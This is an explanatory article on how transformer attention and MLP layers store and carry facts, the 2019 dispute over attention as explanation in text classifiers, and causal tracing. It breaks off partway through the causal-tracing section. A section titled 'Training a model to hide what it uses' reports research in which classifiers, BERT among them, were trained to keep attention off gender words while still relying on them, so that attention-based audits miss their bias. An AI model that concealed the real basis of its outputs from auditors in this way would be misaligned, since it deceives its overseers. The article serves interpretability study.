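# Can changing where a transformer attends change what it knows?

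## How attention and MLP layers divide the work, and what it means for a model to know a fact

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and language models use the half of it that produces text one piece at a time. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece. Most of the computation happens in two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word to another. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron, and called "feed-forward layers" in many papers) transform the information at each word separately.

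A model trained this way also produces factual statements. After "Paris is the capital of", it puts most of its probability on "France". The prompt doesn't contain that word, so the fact has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Researchers who want to find, change or remove facts have often intervened on attention. Whether that affects the fact itself or only how it reaches the output depends on what each kind of layer does and on what "know" means.

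### One prompt, layer by layer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits "Paris is the capital of" into five. In the fact that Paris is the capital of France, "Paris" is usually called the subject, "capital of" the relation and "France" the attribute.

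An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step for position $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

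$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is what the attention layer adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. Information written into the stream stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position, "of", into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

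Each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. "Paris" comes before "capital of", so nothing the model computes at "Paris" can depend on the relation. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) points out that early layers therefore enrich the subject with facts about it before the relation has any effect. The same vector at "Paris" has to serve a question about the river and one about the country. Later positions have to combine the subject with the relation, and only attention moves information between positions.

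### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, eight in the original design. Each head has four weight matrices of its own: query, key, value and output. At "of", the query matrix turns the residual stream into a query vector. At "of" and at every earlier position, the key matrix produces a key vector and the value matrix a value vector. The head then computes

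$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ compares the query with each key and gives a high score where the two point in similar directions. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of components in each query or key vector, keeps them from growing with $d$. Without this scaling, each score would have variance $d$ if the components were independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. All of a head's attention weights on a given text make up its attention pattern. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through the output matrix into the residual stream.

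Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rearrange this in a way that matters for everything that follows. Write $A_{ij}$ for the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head's output at $i$ is then

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The query and key matrices appear only inside $A$ and determine where the head attends. The value and output matrices appear only outside $A$ and determine what the head copies from a position and in what form.

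The split has some odd consequences. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. If one head in such a model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The words "in" and "at" affect only how strongly the head attends to "keep", and attending to "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely.

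In deeper models, where a head attends and what it copies are harder to separate. Later heads compute their queries and keys from vectors that include what earlier heads copied, so changing what one head copies can change where a later head attends.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The MLP layer that follows works on one position at a time. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

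In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret this formula as a memory. Each key $k_i$ is a pattern that the layer compares with its input. The function $f$ typically sets negative matches to zero. For each key that matches, the layer adds the corresponding value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of the match.

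Both kinds of layer have "keys" and "values", but the shared terms are confusing. An attention head computes its keys and values from each text, while an MLP layer's keys and values are weights that stay the same for every text. An MLP layer can therefore add information that no token in the prompt supplied. Unlike an attention head's, its match strengths don't have to add up to 1.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea that MLP layers act as memories on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer, found the 25 training passages that best matched each key, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features (one matched passages ending in "substitutes"), while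 keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

The evidence on the values is weaker. The team checked whether each value vector's top-ranked token matched the token that came next in its key's best-matching passage. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of the slots. A typical input also activates hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every value vector in it. So if an MLP layer stores the fact that Paris is in France, it probably stores it across many slots rather than in one.

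MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which makes them a natural place to look for stored facts, though their size alone doesn't prove that facts are stored there. The division of labour isn't strict, because some attention heads store part of a fact in their weights as well as carrying it along. The 2023 study by Geva and colleagues found heads whose value and output matrices map subjects to attributes.

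### What a change of attention weights can do

Because the residual stream is a sum, we can estimate how much each part of it contributes to the score of "France". The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. Direct logit attribution applies the same matrix to the output of a single head or MLP layer, to estimate how much that component directly adds to a token's score. Chughtai and colleagues extend this by splitting a head's contribution by the position it came from. The logit lens and direct logit attribution are both approximate. They treat the model's rescaling of its vectors as a constant factor, the logit lens is least reliable in early layers, and direct logit attribution leaves out a component's effects through later layers.

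Now take an invented head at the position "of" that attends to two places. Copying from "Paris" at full weight would add 5 to the score of "France". Copying from "capital" would add −1. With attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the head contributes

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 3.8$$

Swap the weights and it contributes

$$0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 0.2$$

If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 3.6 cuts the odds of "France" against any other token by a factor of about 37, which could easily change the model's answer. Yet no weight matrix has changed, and the contribution available from the vector at "Paris" is still 5.

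Changing the attention weights can't move this head above 5 or below −1, because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they can only produce an average. Geometrically, the head's output lies in the convex hull of its value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves this for a single head. If no position holds anything that favours "France", no mixture of them will either, and redirecting the head won't help.

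An average across positions can still favour an answer that no single position ranks first. Chughtai and colleagues use the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". In their account, information from the subject raises the scores of tokens such as "Rome" and "Italy", information from the relation raises the scores of a range of countries, and the sum favours "Italy". Some heads, which they call mixed heads, draw on both sources. In a made-up example, the subject position adds 5 to "Rome" and 4 to "Italy", and the relation position adds 5 to "Spain" and 4 to "Italy". With equal weights, "Italy" gets 4 and the other two get 2.5 each. If either position gets all the weight, "Italy" loses. Reweighting can therefore produce or lose a correct answer using only information that was already present.

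Real models get around the rule that attention weights sum to 1 in a few ways. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that an ordinary model gave 46.7% of its attention, averaged across layers, to the first token of the text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats that token's value vector as close to zero, in line with earlier analyses, so attention to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. If a start-of-text marker before "Paris" takes half the attention, leaving 0.4 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "capital", the head contributes 1.9 instead of 3.8. The head can therefore scale down its output, and an experimenter who moves weight off the marker scales it back up. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS has this scaling built in. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains that the model adds a learned term to the softmax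 denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. Neither mechanism lets a head add anything that its value vectors lack.

The gate that Qiu and colleagues propose goes further by multiplying each number in a head's output by its own factor between 0 and 1, which can push the output outside the hull. Suppose the output is (1, −1) and the direction that raises the score for "France" is (1, 1). The output contributes 0 to that score. A gate that keeps the first number and removes the second changes the contribution to 1. In models with such gates, the averaging argument applies only to a head's output before gating.

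A more general limit, which applies to every deep transformer, is that the argument covers only one head's output, and later layers take that output as input. *Settling* (2026) warns of the same limit in its own version of the argument, since later nonlinear layers can map an average to something that isn't one. In the invented example, a later MLP layer could have a slot that responds only when the head has contributed more than 2 to "France". The slot's strength equals the excess, and its value vector adds 3 to "France" per unit of strength. With the original weights, the strength is 1.8 and the slot adds 5.4. With the swapped weights, it adds nothing, so the gap between the two runs grows from 3.6 to 9. Another key that matches what the head copied from "capital" may also respond now and release a value vector that favours a different word. The attention change can therefore alter what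 the model looks up without creating anything new.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows effects of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model answered "Yes". The researchers then altered the input from which certain heads compute their queries, weakening a component that stands for "yellow" and strengthening one for "red". The heads that respond to matching properties attended less to "banana", the heads that respond to mismatches attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The model's weights still held the association between bananas and yellow, and the heads needed it to produce "No", which is the right answer to whether a banana is red.

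Another of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model normally completes with "Sally". When the team edited the keys of the relevant heads to remove the component that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle, the model could no longer retrieve the name from the prompt and instead offered generic aunt names learned in training. The team had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and suspects that later heads compensate for the ones it disabled. When it froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, it needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. A null result from changing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

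### Three senses of "know"

In the everyday sense, a model knows that Paris is the capital of France if it says so when asked. This is also the oldest test in the field, which *Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces to work from 2019 that credited a model with a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may complete one wording correctly and fail on a paraphrase, so its answer to a single prompt depends on the wording as well as the model.

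A looser sense of knowing a fact counts whatever someone can get out of the model by rewording the question, supplying context, letting the model reason before it answers, sampling many answers or reading its internal states. The strictest sense counts what the weights hold, whether or not it ever reaches the output. From here on, "stored knowledge" means knowledge in this strictest sense, and "access" means the steps in a run of the model that bring stored knowledge to the output.

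Models, including strong ones, often encode a fact without being able to recall it directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model usually gets it right on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage up to the answer. It counts the fact as known only if the model usually answers all four plain questions about it correctly, two in each direction. The direction matters because a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, frontier models at the time, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Across the study, reasoning let models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

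In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. They scored answers first with the model's output probabilities, and then with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, which they trained on separate questions. Across three open-weight models, the classifier's scores showed on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the output probabilities did, though the gap ran from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is a generous measure, because recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing one, but the information that separates right from wrong had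 to be somewhere in the model's computation.

Calderon and colleagues infer stored knowledge from behaviour, and allow that their tasks may miss some encoded facts. Gekhman and colleagues infer it from a trained classifier. Drawing a fact out of a model shows that the weights held it, provided guessing and hints can be ruled out, but failing to draw it out may only mean that nobody has found the right method. Causal tracing instead tries to locate the fact, by damaging the model's input and then restoring single internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer.

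We can sort interventions on attention by whether they change the model's parameters. Overriding attention weights while the model runs leaves the parameters unchanged, so once the override is off, the same prompt gives the same probabilities as before. Such an override can directly change what the model says and what people can draw out of it, but not what the parameters store. The effect on output may still be large, as the banana example shows.

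Training attention toward a target, by contrast, can change weights that store facts, and so can change what the model knows in all three senses. Attention weights are not parameters, since the model computes them anew for each text. To move them closer to the target, training has to change the parameters that produce them, which are the head's query and key matrices and, unless the researchers hold them fixed, the matrices of all earlier layers, including MLP layers.

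That doesn't mean all three will change. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, made models recall facts more reliably without teaching them new ones. It did this by rewarding correct answers that the models already produced, but only rarely. If training can improve access to stored facts without changing them, it can presumably also damage access without changing them. A model trained not to attend to a fact may have lost the fact or only access to it, and its answers can be identical in both cases. Relearning tests are meant to distinguish the two by briefly retraining the model and measuring how fast the fact comes back.

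## Replacing attention weights in text classifiers: the dispute over attention as explanation

Papers on text classifiers often highlighted the input words with the most attention weight and presented them as the reason for the prediction. If those words were the reason, moving the weight to other words should change the prediction. In 2019 several teams tested this by overriding the weights, and the prediction often stayed the same. Researchers have argued since then about what this implies for attention as an explanation.

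Most of the classifiers in the dispute were simpler than transformers. A typical one had a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and carries a running memory along. This encoder produces a vector for every word, the hidden state $h_t$, and because of the running memory that vector can hold information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the weighted average into a prediction:

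$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the final layer's weights, and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. Whatever the classifier has learned, such as that "waste" tends to mark a bad film review, is stored in its parameters, and replacing the $\alpha_t$ by hand does not change them.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained such classifiers on seven two-way tasks, including telling positive film reviews from negative ones, posts about hockey from posts about baseball, and hospital notes of patients with diabetes from those of patients without it. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance,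 and different weights should give a different prediction.

They compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a word's input changes, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how much the output changes. Kendall's τ, which compares the rankings, is 1 if two rankings put the words in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and leave-one-out. On the hockey and baseball posts, it never exceeded 0.14. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the seven classification tasks.

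Jain and Wallace acknowledge that Kendall's τ is lower for long texts, because they contain many unimportant words that are ranked differently by chance. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two still agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by over 0.2 on average.

In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a text classifier's predictions. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. In a negative review containing the words "what a waste of time", the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights,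 which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, the search moved attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. In every dataset, the search found very different weights for many of the texts. The clearest exception was the hospital notes that the model classed as diabetic. A few telltale words probably decide those cases, and moving attention off them changed the output.

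A made-up example shows how the attention weights can matter so little. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the signs of a bad review into every hidden state, so that each state alone would give a score between −4.8 and −4.4. Any weighted average of the states then gives a score in the same range, so the probability of a positive review stays between 0.008 and 0.012.

### Setting the highest weights to zero

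Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the decision, regardless of what the encoder had done to the words. Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. To test a hidden state's importance, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1.

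Removing the single item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, which gives some support to attention as an explanation. But the difference was often tiny, even when the two weights differed by as much as 0.4. One group of models attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, of which there were usually ten or fewer. For these models, in 84 to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removing the highest-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the predicted class.

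Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, from the highest attention weight down, until the predicted class changed. For comparison, they also removed items in order of gradient, the rate at which the decision responds to a small change in each attention weight. If attention ranked importance well, the gradient order should seldom need fewer removals. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals in more than half of the test cases. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

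The encoder made a large difference here too. Models whose encoder used only a word's near neighbours changed their decision after far fewer removals than the recurrent models did. In models with no encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. So the attention layer may weight its inputs sensibly while those inputs no longer correspond to single words.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

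Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but rejected the adversarial weights as evidence. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights independently of the parameters that compute them, running a new search for each text, so no trained model had produced the adversarial weights. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to preserve a single output, and its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not discredit the first, since attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

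"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers. One test was to train the model with every attention weight frozen at the same value, to find out whether the task needs attention. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a number between 0 and 1, fell by less than 0.01. The paper excluded both datasets on the grounds that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it.

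Another test measures how much attention varies by chance. It retrains the ordinary model from eight random starting points. The attention weights stayed surprisingly stable on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They varied a great deal on hospital notes from patients without diabetes, so a strange-looking adversarial pattern is less impressive there.

They then took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a simpler model, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this model too. For the last test they trained an adversary, a complete second classifier trained to match the first one's outputs while attending differently, using one set of parameters for the whole dataset. The table gives the F1 scores, and the last column shows how the simpler model does with the adversary's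 attention weights.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, uniform attention | Simpler model, uniform weights | Simpler model, BiLSTM's weights | Simpler model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

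On all four tasks, a trained adversary matched the original classifier's F1 score while its attention differed from the original by more than 0.4 on average, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. On IMDb, an adversary at a distance of 0.615 still had an F1 score of 0.905. But the last column shows that the adversaries' weights mostly worked poorly in the simpler model. On SST and IMDb they made it worse than uniform weights did, and on diabetes they helped much less than the BiLSTM's weights. Anemia is the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to skewed data in which a handful of words are enough to predict the answer.

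These results support less than either title suggests. The guide test shows that ordinary training leads attention to words that are informative about the task, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words at those positions. The adversary with an F1 of 0.905 shows that a BiLSTM doesn't have to rely on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this limit and distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. They warn researchers against treating attention as the one faithful explanation.

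### Training a model to hide what it uses

An adversary that merely attends differently may look odd to a human reader. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to keep attention off particular words and go on using them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\Big)$$

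$I$ is the set of forbidden words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as more attention goes to those words.

In one task the model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. The team had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender words were a useful clue. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for a model that never saw those words. With the penalty on attention to gender words, that attention fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

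Three graduate students then looked at biographies with the attended words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, so an auditor who relied on attention maps would have missed the manipulated model's bias. The students rated the manipulated highlighting almost as trustworthy as the original, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale.

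The manipulation also worked on BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, which researchers often use for classification. In a task where pronouns alone determined the right label, BERT's average attention to the pronouns fell from 80.8% to under 0.001%, while its accuracy stayed close to 100%. With the pronouns removed, its accuracy was about 73%. The manipulation failed in some cases. In a sentiment task where training discouraged attention to nearly half of each text, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61%, though BERT's stayed at about 90%.

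### Vector size, and methods that follow the whole computation

Attention weights are hard to read as explanations partly because a head's output also depends on the vectors they multiply. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of the full product, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, where $f(x)$ is the attended vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 6 contributes 0.6, more than the 0.4 contributed by a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5.

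The correction reversed a well-known finding about BERT. Earlier work had found that many heads attend heavily to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and found that the separator's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are higher, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Vector length also reduces the influence of common words in BERT. It rose with a word's rarity (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weight hardly changed with rarity (0.06).

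Length is still a crude measure, because two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the model.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Gradient-times-input, for example, estimates a word's effect along the whole path from input to prediction by multiplying the word's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. Attention weights describe only one point on that path, where each word's vector may already contain information from other words. Ease of computation is not much of a reason to prefer attention, since a gradient takes one backward pass and about a line of code. Researchers had also been judging attention by how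 well it matched gradients, so they might as well have used the gradients.

Saliency methods also have problems. If a method deletes words, the output may change because the damaged text is unlike anything in the training data. Scoring each word separately also can't show that two words matter only in combination.

The argument had rested on experiments until Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the relation exactly for a small transformer-style classifier with one attention layer. With a single head, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of word $t$ is

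$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \Big[\, W_V^{\top} w + \frac{w \cdot (v_t - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_K^{\top} q \,\Big]$$

Here $w$ is the final layer's weight vector, $v_t$ the word's value vector, $\bar{v}$ the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, $q$ the query and $d$ its number of components. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the head copies from the word, and the second is the effect of changing how strongly the head attends to the word. The second term is zero if the word's value vector contributes exactly as much to the output as $\bar{v}$ does.

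Attention multiplies both terms, so gradients and attention weights must be somewhat related in this model. But the brackets also contain the value matrix and the final layer, which a map of attention weights leaves out. These determine whether a word counts for or against the prediction, which an attention weight can't show because it is never negative. If $w \cdot v_t$ is zero, the word's own contribution is zero however much attention it gets. Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar result for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in output. For long texts, a word's LIME score is roughly proportional to its attention weight times its value's effect on the output, minus the same product for the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. The proofs cover one layer with no MLP, and they caution that the relation to attention may not hold in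 deeper models.

### From one attention layer to many

Attention weights can mislead in transformers too, as the BERT results show, and the cause is similar. A transformer has no recurrent encoder, but its earlier attention layers also mix information between positions, so by the middle of the network the vector at "waste" no longer represents that word alone. Information also has more ways around any one attention pattern in a transformer, because other heads work in parallel and the residual stream carries each position's vector past every attention layer. In the BiLSTM classifier, everything has to pass through a single weighted average.

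Attention weights hardly matter when classifying a review, which takes one decision from many redundant clues, but they matter more in translation. Bastings and Filippova point to evidence that translation models get much worse with uniform attention, and Pruthi and colleagues saw this in a recurrent English-to-German translator. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 24.4 with ordinary attention, 18.5 with uniform attention and 14.9 with none. Yet training could cut the translator's attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 7% while lowering the score only to 23.7.

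In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya tried to make language models use context better by adding a constant to the attention scores of function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas. This raised attention to those tokens by 16 to 24%, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. Predictions may have got worse in a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and in OPT-1.3B gains and losses cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what the model has computed at their positions, not through the attention they receive.

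That is more than the experiment can support. The average weight rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014, and the team confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions back. It ran the Llama models with just two random seeds each, and all four models are tiny by current standards. The result shows that increasing attention to a whole class of tokens doesn't necessarily help, but it is weak evidence about attention to a word that holds the answer.

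Outputs can also differ when attention is similar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares runs where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with runs where it used the word anyway, at the step where the model made that choice. Where the pull toward the word was strongest, the word's mention in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and "Do not" got 0.6% in both. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a few heads that behave quite differently.

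*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses attention to estimate which parts of a prompt influenced an answer, and shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of heads. It defines a part's influence as how much deleting that part lowers the answer's probability. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, reads an account of a football game and lists the lengths of a kicker's three field goals. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to those three numbers, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to seemingly unrelated text.

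Their method gives each head a coefficient and adds up the weighted attention:

$$\text{influence of part } i \approx \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(i)$$

To fit the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they delete random parts of many training prompts and measure the effects. The fitted method needs no deletions for a new prompt, and it predicts influence about as well as methods that run many deletions for every example. Plain averages over heads are sometimes quite inaccurate. So the attention weights of a modern language model contain reliable information about which text it used, but the researchers needed deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each head.

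### Why a head attends where it does

None of this work explains why a head attends to one position rather than another. Since 2025 several groups have taken that up by splitting the attention score, the number that goes into the softmax, into parts with recognisable meanings. They usually start with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few features out of a large stock. A feature might respond to first names, say, or to amounts. Because the score is a product of a query and a key, it becomes a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this out, in slightly different notation, as

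$$s = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \text{constant and single-feature terms}$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the position that attends, $z'_j$ the strength of feature $j$ at the position it attends to, and $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the two features after the query and key matrices have transformed them. A large positive term means that this pair of features draws the head's attention.

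Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, who ran the banana and Aunt Sally experiments described earlier, used this decomposition to find the features they then altered. They also applied it to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. An earlier analysis had shown only that the model copied "B" from the option. The decomposition showed that the heads involved attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. When the team weakened that feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer shifted.

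So the model had already identified 1945 as the right date by the time these heads attended to it. The team traced the "correct answer" feature back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but could not trace it through the part of the computation that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. The analysis shows how the answer reached the output, but not where the model stores the date.

The method also doesn't fully explain attention weights. It explains the score at each position, but the weight there depends on the scores at every other position too. The team has no automatic way to find the features that keep a head from attending elsewhere.

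In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found small subspaces in large language models where queries and keys line up. Some represent categories of meaning, and others represent which items belong together. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) first trains a model further so that it uses few attention links, then lists the features behind a single link in a sentence about opposites. In that example, the query and key features explain why the head attends, and the value and output matrices separately turn "large" into "small". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that the features that set the attention score are not necessarily the ones that matter for what the head passes on. A full explanation of why a head attends to a word can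 therefore leave out what information the head takes from that word.

### What an unchanged prediction leaves open

Pruthi and colleagues also tested where the models' information came from. They took classifiers trained to label biographies by gender while putting little attention on pronouns, and set any remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The BiLSTM still labelled over 99% of cases correctly, whereas a BiLSTM that never saw the pronouns reached only 63.3%. The recurrent encoder had copied information from the pronouns into the hidden states of neighbouring words, where the attention layer picked it up.

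The same override reduced the accuracy of a model without an encoder to about 50%, which is chance. In that model, a pronoun can influence the prediction only through its own attention weight. Training had compensated for the tiny weights by lengthening the pronouns' vectors, so before the override the model was more than 99% accurate with a few percent or less of its attention on pronouns.

In both models, the parameters still associated "she" with the label "female". The encoder-free model's accuracy fell to chance because it had lost access to the pronoun. The BiLSTM kept its accuracy because it had a second route to the same evidence. Each model's predictions under changed attention depended on whether information from the pronoun could still reach the classifier, and did not show where the association was stored.

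The uncertainty is greater with "Paris is the capital of" because the answer isn't in the text. If the model still predicts "France" after one head's attention is changed, another head may have carried the information, or an earlier layer may already have moved it to the final position. The fact could have come from an MLP layer at "Paris" or from the value and output matrices of some head, and the unchanged prediction is consistent with all of these possibilities.

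## Restoring damaged activations to find where facts are stored

Replacing attention weights can't show whether a fact comes from an MLP layer or an attention head. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for the source. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall a fact at the last token of its subject.

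### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the model's embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about the subject but still receives "is in downtown" intact. In the restoration run, the researchers use the same noisy embeddings but replace the damaged vector at one chosen layer and token position with the clean one. The later layers then process a mixture of damaged and clean vectors as usual.

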